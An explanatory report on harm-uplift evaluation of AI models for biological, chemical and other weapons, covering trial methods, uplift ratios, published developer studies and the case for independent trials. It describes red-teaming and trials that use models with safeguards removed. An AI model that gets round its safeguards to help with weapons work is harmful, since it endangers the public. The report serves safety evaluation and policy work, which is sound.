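# Making harm-uplift evaluation standard practice: who should run the studies, who should pay and who should see the results

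## What a harm-uplift evaluation measures

A harm-uplift evaluation measures harm uplift, which is how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to do something harmful, beyond what that person could already do with a search engine, published papers and ordinary software. Most published studies deal with biological or chemical attacks, and a few with cyberattacks or with radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) could list only nine public evaluations, eight of them by companies that develop AI models.

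The idea nevertheless appears in the safety policies of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. As Vaccaro and colleagues note, OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic to identifying models that could "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. "Counterfactual" means that a model's help matters only to the extent that the person would have done worse without it. To measure this, researchers have to compare people working with the model to others working without it.

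Researchers call an experiment of this kind a human uplift study. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define it as a study that uses a randomised controlled trial or a similar method to measure how much access to an AI system changes human performance on a task. They call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI does not help. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, compares such studies to drug trials, which start small and controlled and then expand to real conditions.

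Organisations define "uplift" differently, so two that both report it may have measured different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK government's institute uses the word only for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next.

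### What benchmarks, expert ratings and red-teaming leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score a model. It is quick to run, and anyone with the questions can repeat it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in laboratory work with viruses, a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists. But that score measures only the model's performance, not whether a novice can get the same answers from it, notice errors in them, and act on the correct ones.

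Benchmark scores can understate or overstate how much a model helps someone, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Someone who spends hours checking several models against each other may learn more than any single reply contains, while someone who asks poor questions will learn less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) observed the second case in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, where models that do well on such tests gave novices no significant gain in a real laboratory. Scores on safety benchmarks also tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present ordinary progress as progress in safety.

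In expert ratings, specialists read what the model produced and judge how accurate or dangerous it is. These ratings can differ greatly from uplift, as a study of a pre-release Amazon model shows. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write attack plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains, some with the model and some with a search engine only. Specialists judged the model's instruction expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones. But when graders compared the plans without knowing which had been written with the model, only in the radiological domain were the model-assisted plans better by the margin the team had set in advance. The most likely explanation is that the model gave good chemical instruction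 that people could also piece together from the web. The biological and nuclear results fit this explanation, with 19% and 26% of cases at expert level and no material uplift.

In red-teaming, testers try to coax a model into producing dangerous material. If they succeed, they have proved that the model can produce it, but they normally don't check whether a user could do anything with the output. Reports also rarely include what a motivated person could have found by an ordinary search. Gupta and colleagues accept red-teaming as a way to discover failures, but not as a basis for saying that access to a model helps non-experts in general.

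### Three conditions

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study measure performance on the same tasks in at least three conditions:

- Human alone: people or teams work with search engines, documentation and whatever else they would normally have, but no AI model.
- AI alone: the model does the tasks by itself.
- Human with AI: people work with the model through the same interface that they would have in real life.

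The human-alone condition provides the baseline that red-teaming lacks. Participants in it must still have ordinary tools, or the study will exaggerate what the model adds.

Many trials omit the AI-alone condition, presumably because the worry is about people, but it helps in interpreting the results. Suppose a person with a model scores 40 out of 100. If the model alone also scores 40, the person may only be copying its answers. If the model alone scores 70, the person is lowering the score, and the measured uplift will probably grow as users learn to rely on the model more sensibly. Zhang and colleagues found mostly the second pattern. On a molecular biology test, novices with access to several models scored 0.253 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a model working alone scored 0.492. The uplift measured in that study therefore applies to novices who use models as they did in 2025.

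For the same reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to set in advance the conditions that could raise uplift, and to vary them where possible. These conditions are training in using the model, added software tools, more computing time per answer, specialised retraining of the model, and repeated practice.

### The uplift ratio and the synergy ratio

Write H for the score of humans alone, AI for the score of the model alone, and HAI for the score of humans with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues define the uplift ratio as

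U = HAI / H

A value of 1 means no uplift, and a value below 1 means that the model made people worse. They define a synergy ratio as well:

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

Here the denominator is the better of the two solo scores, so S exceeds 1 only if the person and the model do better together than either does alone.

On a test marked out of 100, people alone might score 20, the model alone 40, and people with the model 50. Then U = 50/20 = 2.5 and S = 50/40 = 1.25. If people with the model had scored 40 instead, U would still be 2, but S would be 1, because they would have doubled their score without improving on the model's own.

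Safety decisions depend mainly on U, because what an attacker can do with a model matters more than whether the person or the model contributes the ability. S helps to explain where the uplift comes from. On a test about human pathogens in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices alone scored 0.104, the models alone averaged 0.411 and novices with models scored 0.413, so U was about 4 and S was almost exactly 1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. This is weak evidence of synergy, because some participants had found the questions posted online.

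U is attractive because it has no units. A study that counts correct answers and another that counts minutes can both report "twice as good", a phrase that readers without statistical training understand. Anthropic has used the same ratio in its own studies. But a ratio is meaningful only on a scale where zero means nothing achieved, and many rubrics for attack plans have no such zero. If graders mark plans from 1 to 5 and the average rises from 2 to 4, U is 2. Relabelling the same scale 0 to 4 changes those averages to 1 and 3, so U becomes 3.

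### When the baseline is close to zero

The more serious problem with U is that it leaves out the size of H. U is 5 whether a model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%. Among 1,000 people who try, the model adds 4 successes in the first case and 400 in the second.

Real results show the same effect, but milder. The scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

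| Task | Human alone | Human with AI | U | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 | +0.226 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 | +0.611 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 | +0.309 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 | −0.048 |

The virology test shows the greatest uplift as a ratio but, of the three tasks on which the models helped, the smallest gain as a difference. The Long-Form Virology row shows how much measured uplift depends on the baseline. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of what a model could have added. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the figure deserves little weight. The study's headline number, 4.16, is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two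 groups. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so U was about 3.4.

If H is zero, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", meaning that the model has enabled the person to do something they could not do at all without it, and that the case calls for the closest scrutiny. This is sensible if the true success rate without the model is zero, but misleading if the zero comes from a small sample. If none of 20 people without the model succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and a single lucky success among 20 people with the model would make U infinite.

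Success rates just above zero are hardly more informative than rates of zero. Hong and colleagues recorded 4 successes among 77 people with models and 5 among 76 without. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

One alternative is to use differences. Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale's range. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, gives a gain of 15 percentage points as its example of a worrying future result. But a difference can hide an important gain when the starting rate is low. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would fall far short of either figure, yet for an attack that could kill thousands it might be the rise that matters most. Evaluators should publish H, AI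 and HAI themselves, with their uncertainty, so that readers can compute both ratios and differences. Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to publish all three.

### The vocabulary of trials

Randomisation means that chance decides who gets the model. If participants chose for themselves, those who used it might differ from the rest in skill or motivation, and that difference would also affect the results.

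Participants in the control group work without the model. Keeping AI away from them has become harder now that search engines show AI-written answers above the search results. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits such answers.

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so that researchers cannot pick the most convenient outcome afterwards. For dangerous subjects, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a restricted-access register, because the plan itself may contain sensitive methods.

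A proxy task is a safe task that stands in for a dangerous one because the two seem to need similar skills. For example, growing a harmless virus can stand in for growing a lethal one. The least certain part of the method is how well the safe task represents the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by a list of 18 features, such as the expertise and materials it needs, computing how similar two tasks are, and then checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. Nobody can run this check on the dangerous task itself, so researchers have to test the method on pairs of safe tasks and extrapolate.

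*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot with people who had never worked in a laboratory, separates knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", the ability to do the laboratory work. Written plans and test questions measure only knowledge. Nobody carried out the attack plans in the Amazon study, so the specialists' estimates of success were informed guesses.

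Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, offering U = 5 as an example. The number of people needed depends almost entirely on the baseline. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study needs about 30 people in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 50%, and nearly 5,000 in each to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. A study large enough to detect a fivefold effect can easily miss a twofold one.

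Methodologists disagree about which mistake to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so they keep the usual 5% significance level and warn against strict corrections for testing many outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a level of 0.5% for new causal claims, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Meeting the stricter level at the same power takes about 50% more participants. The 5% level seems right for decisions about safeguards, because a false alarm means some unnecessary filtering, while a missed effect could mean releasing a dangerous model without protection. At either level, a non-significant result is not proof of safety unless the study also shows that any effect must be small.

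### Who is involved and what they disagree about

Five kinds of organisation have a part in this work, and Vaccaro and colleagues make requests of nearly all of them.

- Developers have the models and decide when to release them. They should estimate uplift before release, run human studies on the most serious scenarios, and print the three scores, the ratios and the confidence intervals in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model.
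- Third-party evaluators, such as METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, test models that others have built. The proposals do not mention them separately; they ask "researchers" in general to develop theories of how uplift arises, test them in preregistered studies of adequate size, and share tools for forecasting it.
- Funders include philanthropic bodies such as Sentinel Bio and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, both of which helped pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues. They should set aside money for uplift research, make preregistration and secure storage of data a condition of grants, and keep small, fast grants ready for sudden jumps in capability.
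- Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test advanced models on behalf of the public. They should keep secure registers of results and combine data from different developers.
- Regulators write and enforce the rules. They should set levels of uplift above which a review becomes compulsory.

These requests leave open who should run the studies, and there are four main views. Some people would leave them to developers, who have the unreleased models and need the answers soonest. Others favour independent groups with pooled funding, partly because long trials do not fit commercial release schedules. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months. A third group prefers government institutes, which can hold secret material and compare rival companies. A fourth doubts that anyone should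 run human studies routinely. Vaccaro and colleagues partly agree with this last group, and propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and reserving human trials for spot checks and alarming forecasts.

Four disputes lie behind these views. The most practical is about money and skilled staff. GovAI names talent, especially people who can run the operations of a trial, as a bigger obstacle than cost. The second is about whether an evaluator can be independent of a developer that pays it and controls its access to the model. The third is about confidentiality, since details that let outsiders check a study may also help an attacker or a competitor. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them, and three of those studies will probably never be made public. The last is about legal duty. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and laws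 in New York and California require developers to report on their safety tests, but people still disagree about whether a government should compel a company to run a trial with human participants, which may take months.

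## The case for developers running their own studies

A developer can test a model on people while still deciding how to release it. Outsiders have to wait for the public release unless the developer gives them early access. Anthropic has made the most use of this head start, running five of the nine studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list.

The developer also chooses which version of the model participants use. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters called safety classifiers block others. If participants kept running into refusals, the study would mostly measure how well these protections work, but someone who got around them or stole the model could use its full abilities. Anthropic has therefore given participants a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the safeguards that make it refuse, when it had one.

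A large human study can take months, but a developer can save time by testing an unfinished model. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic ran its human trial on an earlier snapshot (a copy saved during development) and used automated tests to check that the finished model performed about equally well. Testing a snapshot can underestimate uplift, though. In an earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic used one that was probably less capable than the released model, so the uplift it measured was probably too low.

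The developer must also act on a study's results. An outside group could report the same findings, but only the developer can change its product in response. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has to decide whether each new model has crossed a capability threshold and needs stronger protection. After finding some uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic kept its existing level of protection but sped up work on classifiers because it expected that the next model might need them.

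Developers who run their own studies can also keep the detailed results secret. Those results would show an attacker which steps a model helps with most. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results from the public but gives the complete assessment to its outside testers. For nuclear weapons, though, secrecy is a reason for the government to run the tests. Anthropic leaves that testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only general findings with the company because the details are classified or otherwise sensitive.

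Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wants trials with real people in situations close to the feared attack. Its reasons are much the same as those of Vaccaro and colleagues.

### How developers word their thresholds

In 2025, Anthropic's main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections. A model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The next threshold, ASL-4, covered models that could "substantially uplift moderately-resourced state programs".

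By June 2026 Anthropic had replaced these with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only. CB-1 applies to known weapons that could cause a catastrophe and keeps the wording about people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 applies to new weapons. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic defines it as the ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development.

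Other companies have worded their commitments differently. OpenAI's refers to "meaningful" assistance, and Google has promised to track help with "high impact cyber attacks". A developer has to turn words like "significantly" and "meaningful" into something a study can measure.

Anthropic's 2025 analysis suggested that an uplift ratio of 5 or more in a realistic trial would add significant risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. The company applied similar limits to trials in which people only wrote plans, although it considered such trials much weaker evidence about real attacks. It also preregistered that an average score of 80% among people with access to the model would be a sign of ASL-3 ability.

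In Anthropic's 2025 trial of the Claude 4 models, the control group averaged 25%, so the ratio could not have exceeded 4 even if everyone else had written a perfect plan. The upper limit therefore could not be reached, and only the lower limit of 2.8, which corresponds to an average of 70%, could affect the decision.

### The published studies

The table below covers the developer studies listed by Vaccaro and colleagues and trials from 2026. The details of the OpenAI and Meta studies, and of the two Anthropic studies with 30 and 24 people, come from Vaccaro and colleagues.

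| Developer and date | Task | Participants | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research for creating a biological threat | 100, in four groups of 25 | U = 1.15, not significant |
| Meta, 2024 | Plan a chemical or biological attack | Number not given | Not significant, no scores |
| Meta, 2024 | Cybersecurity challenge | 62 of its own staff | Not significant, no scores |
| Anthropic, by March 2025 | Answer questions on weapons risks | 30, in groups of 10 | Not significant, no scores |
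| Anthropic, early 2025 | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | Number not given | U ≈ 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Acquire an infectious virus | 24, in groups of 8 | Not significant, no scores |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | Groups of 8–10 | U = 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Protocol for reconstructing a virus | PhD-level experts, number not given | U = 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 |
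| Amazon, 2026 | Attack plans in four domains | 527 | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three | Moderate to high uplift by the teams' own account, no ratio |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Novel chemical agent | 7 chemists with the model, 3 without | Uplift over the control group, no ratio |

The 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's. OpenAI's was the largest of the early studies and the only one in the list whose data outsiders can examine. It measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and difficulty, and a single ratio of 1.15 doesn't show whether the results differed between these measures. With 25 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.8 standard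 deviations or larger. The result was therefore compatible with moderate help from the model.

Meta's cybersecurity study used a within-subjects design, in which the same 62 people took part in every stage. This design removes differences in skill between groups, but practice in one stage can look like help from the model in the next. Meta did not report how many people took part in its study of chemical and biological attacks.

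Vaccaro and colleagues also record the sample size for the Claude 4 trial as missing, but the system card reports groups of 8 to 10. These groups are very small for a decision about mass-casualty weapons. The Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues shows that a trial of an unreleased model can recruit hundreds of people.

By mid-2025 most leading developers seem not to have published a human uplift study of their current models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It presumably left out the older OpenAI and Meta studies because they concerned earlier models. Google had asked specialists to rate the accuracy of its models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about weapons, but that was not an uplift study.

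### Two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Vaccaro and colleagues list two different ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one task, drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The first, 2.1, comes from the model's own system card, and the second, 1.5, comes from the Claude 4 card three months later.

In one trial, Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to write plans, which the consulting firm Deloitte marked against a detailed rubric. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Outside participants, recruited through the company Sepal AI, averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% and 57%. The ratio was about 2.1 in both cases, which is mildly reassuring about using employees as participants.

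The second figure does not seem to come from a new trial. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic refers to the trial from the previous round and attributes 1.53 to "Deloitte's updated rubric". This suggests that Deloitte rescored the old plans with the new rubric. Anthropic did not publish the new scores or explain the changes to the rubric. It also did not say whether 1.53 covers the employees, the outside participants or both, so some of the difference could come from a different selection of participants.

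If the rubric explains the whole drop, a change in marking cut the measured uplift by 27%, even though the model and what people wrote stayed the same. That drop is larger than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 1.70 under the new rubric. A reader comparing 2.1 with 1.70 would conclude that the newer model helped people less, but comparing the two models under the same rubric suggests it helped slightly more.

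Re-marking the old plans was good practice, because it let Anthropic compare its models on one scale. But the earlier figure is still in circulation. Vaccaro and colleagues print both figures with no note about the rubric, so anyone who plots uplift over time from their list will get a false trend.

The choice of rubric may also have mattered for the decision about Claude Opus 4. Its ratio of 2.53 was under the 2.8 limit, but would have been about 3.5 if the old rubric had raised it in the same proportion as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has published results for Opus 4 plans marked with the old rubric.

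People with Opus 4 averaged 63%, against 25% in the control group, with a reported spread of 13 points either way in both groups. The ratio of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protection. If the spreads are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which supports that judgment because it includes 2.8. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.5, which is entirely below the limit, and Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the extra protection.

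This is probably the best example of a developer's trial serving its purpose. It was small and quick, and it helped Anthropic decide to treat two models differently before releasing them. It also led the company towards the more expensive option, which is some evidence that a firm won't always interpret its own results in its favour. But the trial was one of several pieces of evidence, and specialists who questioned Opus 4 had also found more risk at some steps on the path to a weapon.

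### A near miss for Claude Opus 4.5

Six months later Anthropic reported a trial aimed at ASL-4, in which PhD-level experts were asked to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric. Anthropic had preregistered two results as important signals: an uplift ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 in the group with the model.

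The group with the model averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 1.97 times the control group's average, and the average number of critical failures was 5.8. These figures imply that the control group averaged about 0.34, so the group with the model would have needed about 0.678 to reach a ratio of 2. That difference of about 0.01 is almost certainly smaller than the uncertainty in the trial, but Anthropic did not report the number of participants, which is needed to calculate that uncertainty.

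The time limit mattered too. Participants in this trial had four days, while those in the earlier trial of Claude Opus 4, which produced a ratio of 1.82, had two. The extra time appears to have helped people without the model, since the control group's average works out at about 0.27 in the earlier trial, lower than in this one. Measured against that lower average, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would have been 2.4. Anthropic was right to use a separate control group for each trial, because it would be unfair to compare people who had four days with people who had two. But a developer that sets a threshold as a ratio also has to fix the time limit, or the threshold will mean something different each time.

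Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 did not need ASL-4 protection. It called its thresholds highly conservative because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. It also cited other tests, including specialist red-teaming that found some increase in risk. The number of critical failures supports this decision better than the ratio does, because a ratio of 1.97 should not lead to a different conclusion than a ratio of 2.03.

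### The record in 2026

Anthropic continued to run human studies in 2026. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes what Anthropic calls a Creative Biology Uplift Trial. The fullest account is in the June card for Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic also released to the public, with added safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.

In the biological trial for Mythos 5, each of the five teams had a PhD biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but graders found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic doesn't describe any teams working without the model, so the uplift in this trial is what participants believed they had gained. People often judge this poorly, which is the reason for having a control group.

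In the chemical trial, seven chemists with PhDs worked alone with the model, while a control group of three others had only the internet. Outside specialists graded the results. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the control group but doesn't give scores. With three people in that group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the average a great deal.

A third exercise gave Anthropic its strongest sign that Mythos 5 might meet CB-2. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world leaders in the relevant field, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' pairs beat all three specialists' pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work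 would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

The result is striking, but the exercise did not measure uplift. Every pair had the model, so the graders' estimate had to substitute for a control group. The ranking could also be due to chance. If the six pairs had been equally good and ranked at random, general pairs would have taken the top two places one time in five. CB-2 is about replacing rare expertise, and a direct test would compare ordinary scientists who have the model with leading specialists who do not.

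Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. The human studies supplied evidence on both sides. The rice exercise, red-teaming by experts and an automated test on viral proteins counted towards CB-2. The evidence against came from the trials and the red-teaming, where Anthropic observed that the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also admitted that it could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work.

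The human studies made little difference for CB-1. Anthropic applies that level of protection by default unless it finds compelling evidence that a model does not need it, which reduces the need for a trial. For CB-2, Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biological research, although it had decided that the model was below the threshold.

The Mythos 5 card gives no uplift ratio for either trial and no numerical limit to compare one with. Anthropic's reporting on this point is less precise than in 2025, when readers could check its arithmetic. The change may be reasonable, because a ratio is a poor measure of whether a model can replace a specialist. But outsiders now have only Anthropic's description of the evidence and no simple way to dispute how it weighed that evidence.

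A developer can also reuse a judgment about its strongest model when it releases another that is no more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes overall that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one. In June, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 and judged that it would give limited help to people who could not otherwise build such weapons. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model and judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5. A company that reasons this way doesn't have to repeat a trial for every release, but an error in the study of its strongest model carries over to the others.

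In September Anthropic again judged that its newest top model, Mythos 5.1, met CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

### Whether results from different firms can be compared

Vaccaro and colleagues object that companies have turned similar promises into incompatible studies, and the published results support this objection. OpenAI reported a ratio of 1.15, and Anthropic reported 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the two companies set different tasks and marked them differently, these ratios do not show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more dangerous than the model OpenAI had tested a year earlier. Anthropic alone reported three ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.1 and 1.53 for the weapons plan and 1.32 for the virus protocol.

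The problem is made worse by missing detail in published uplift studies, which Paskov and colleagues note often omit important parts of their methods for safety reasons. They give Anthropic as an example. They also approached 53 people with experience of such studies for interviews. Sixteen agreed, but only one of them worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach more. They suspect this was due more to limits on what employees may disclose than to a lack of interest.

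Developers have a fair reply, which can be pieced together from Anthropic's cards. A company runs a trial to find out whether its model has crossed its own threshold, so a task that closely matches the feared attack is more useful than a generic one that every firm could share. Methods also have to change as people learn. Anthropic, for example, presented its ASL-4 limits as provisional and asked more virologists to comment on the trial. Developers also already have a common measure, the Virology Capabilities Test, which they share through the Frontier Model Forum.

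The first part of this reply is convincing for release decisions, because a company can protect its own model without knowing how a competitor's would have scored. The shared benchmark is less helpful because it involves no users. It has also lost much of its value as a warning. Expert virologists average 22.1% on it, while Mythos 5 scored 56%. Anthropic already considered it saturated in May 2025, when even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the expert average.

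The reply is weakest for regulators and anyone else who has to judge several companies at once. They cannot tell whether one firm's model is safer or its rubric is stricter, and the firm that wants to release the model usually chose or commissioned the rubric.

Companies could make their results more comparable without giving up their own tasks. They could keep old plans and regrade them whenever the rubric changes, as Deloitte seems to have done, and publish the old and new scores side by side. They could keep the time limit constant, or run a small group under the old limit when they change it. They could also add one harmless proxy task that every firm uses, with the same instructions and an outside grader. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that developers run their studies with government institutes where possible, partly to make results from different models comparable.

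## The case for independent groups with pooled funding

An independent team can give several companies' models to people who do the same tasks under the same time limit, and have the same graders mark the results. That would remove most of the obstacles that make developers' own studies hard to compare. A team that stays together can also reuse its methods in later trials, and it can publish results that a company might prefer to keep private. Supporters of pooled funding, in which several companies or foundations pay into one programme, hope it will stop any single funder from controlling the work.

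### The argument for a standing team

Luca Righetti made the fullest case for this arrangement in an essay for METR in February 2026, after helping to run a large trial with the research non-profit Active Site. Much of his argument is about timing. Companies can no longer rule out serious biological risk by showing that their models do worse than experts on benchmarks, so researchers need trials with people. But a rigorous trial takes many weeks, and a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four frontier models came out during the Active Site trial.

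Righetti therefore wants companies to keep running benchmarks on every model while a specialist team runs a large trial about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean for real users. If decision makers needed evidence all the time, the team could run a continuous trial and recruit new participants as new models appeared.

Under this plan, results may arrive after the models are in public use. Righetti thinks this is tolerable if the release is reversible. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, and a few months of higher risk may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, which people download and run themselves. A trial after its release could only inform the decision about releasing the next model.

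Practical experience supports keeping the same people together. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year. They had to design and pilot laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. Righetti expects later trials to go faster because the team has now done this once. Companies could gain the same experience, but each would need its own laboratory and specialists for work that comes up a few times a year.

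Righetti is a senior author of the trial, and his essay encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, so he is not a neutral judge of who should do this work. Still, anyone can check his point about timing against the dates of model releases.

### How the Active Site trial worked

Hong and colleagues tested whether novices without human help could do the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people around Boston and ran 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

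The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. The team told participants what they had to achieve but not how. They had to work out a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and try again if they failed.

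The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off. Participants in the second group could switch between models and received new ones during the trial, including GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. Firewalls blocked the control group from using AI tools, including the AI answers in search engines.

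Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from the two groups before passing them on. The team preregistered the trial and registered its analysis plan before its analysts knew who had used AI. It lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial had ended but before the unblinding, so it could not have chosen a mark that favoured one group.

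### What the novices achieved

The non-profit Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for individual tasks. The table combines these with the more exact figures from Hong and colleagues for cell culture and the core sequence.

| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
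| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome (ratio 0.79), but the confidence interval was wide (0.24 to 2.62), so the models may have helped or hindered.

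The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, though the evidence is only suggestive. Participants with AI succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates had a P value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and would have one of around 0.1 on the usual two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% with AI against 62.5% without) and statistically significant. But leaving out people who dropped out weakens the protection that randomisation gives, and cell culture was one of several tasks compared.

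Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range. The interval for the main outcome happens to have the same upper limit.) Their estimate for the core sequence itself was 1.32. They also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

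The team devised this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it carries less weight than a preregistered result. But it uses far more of the data than a comparison based only on the nine people who finished the core sequence, and other versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices a little help, but not a lot. The upper limit of 2.62 is just under the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable in 2025.

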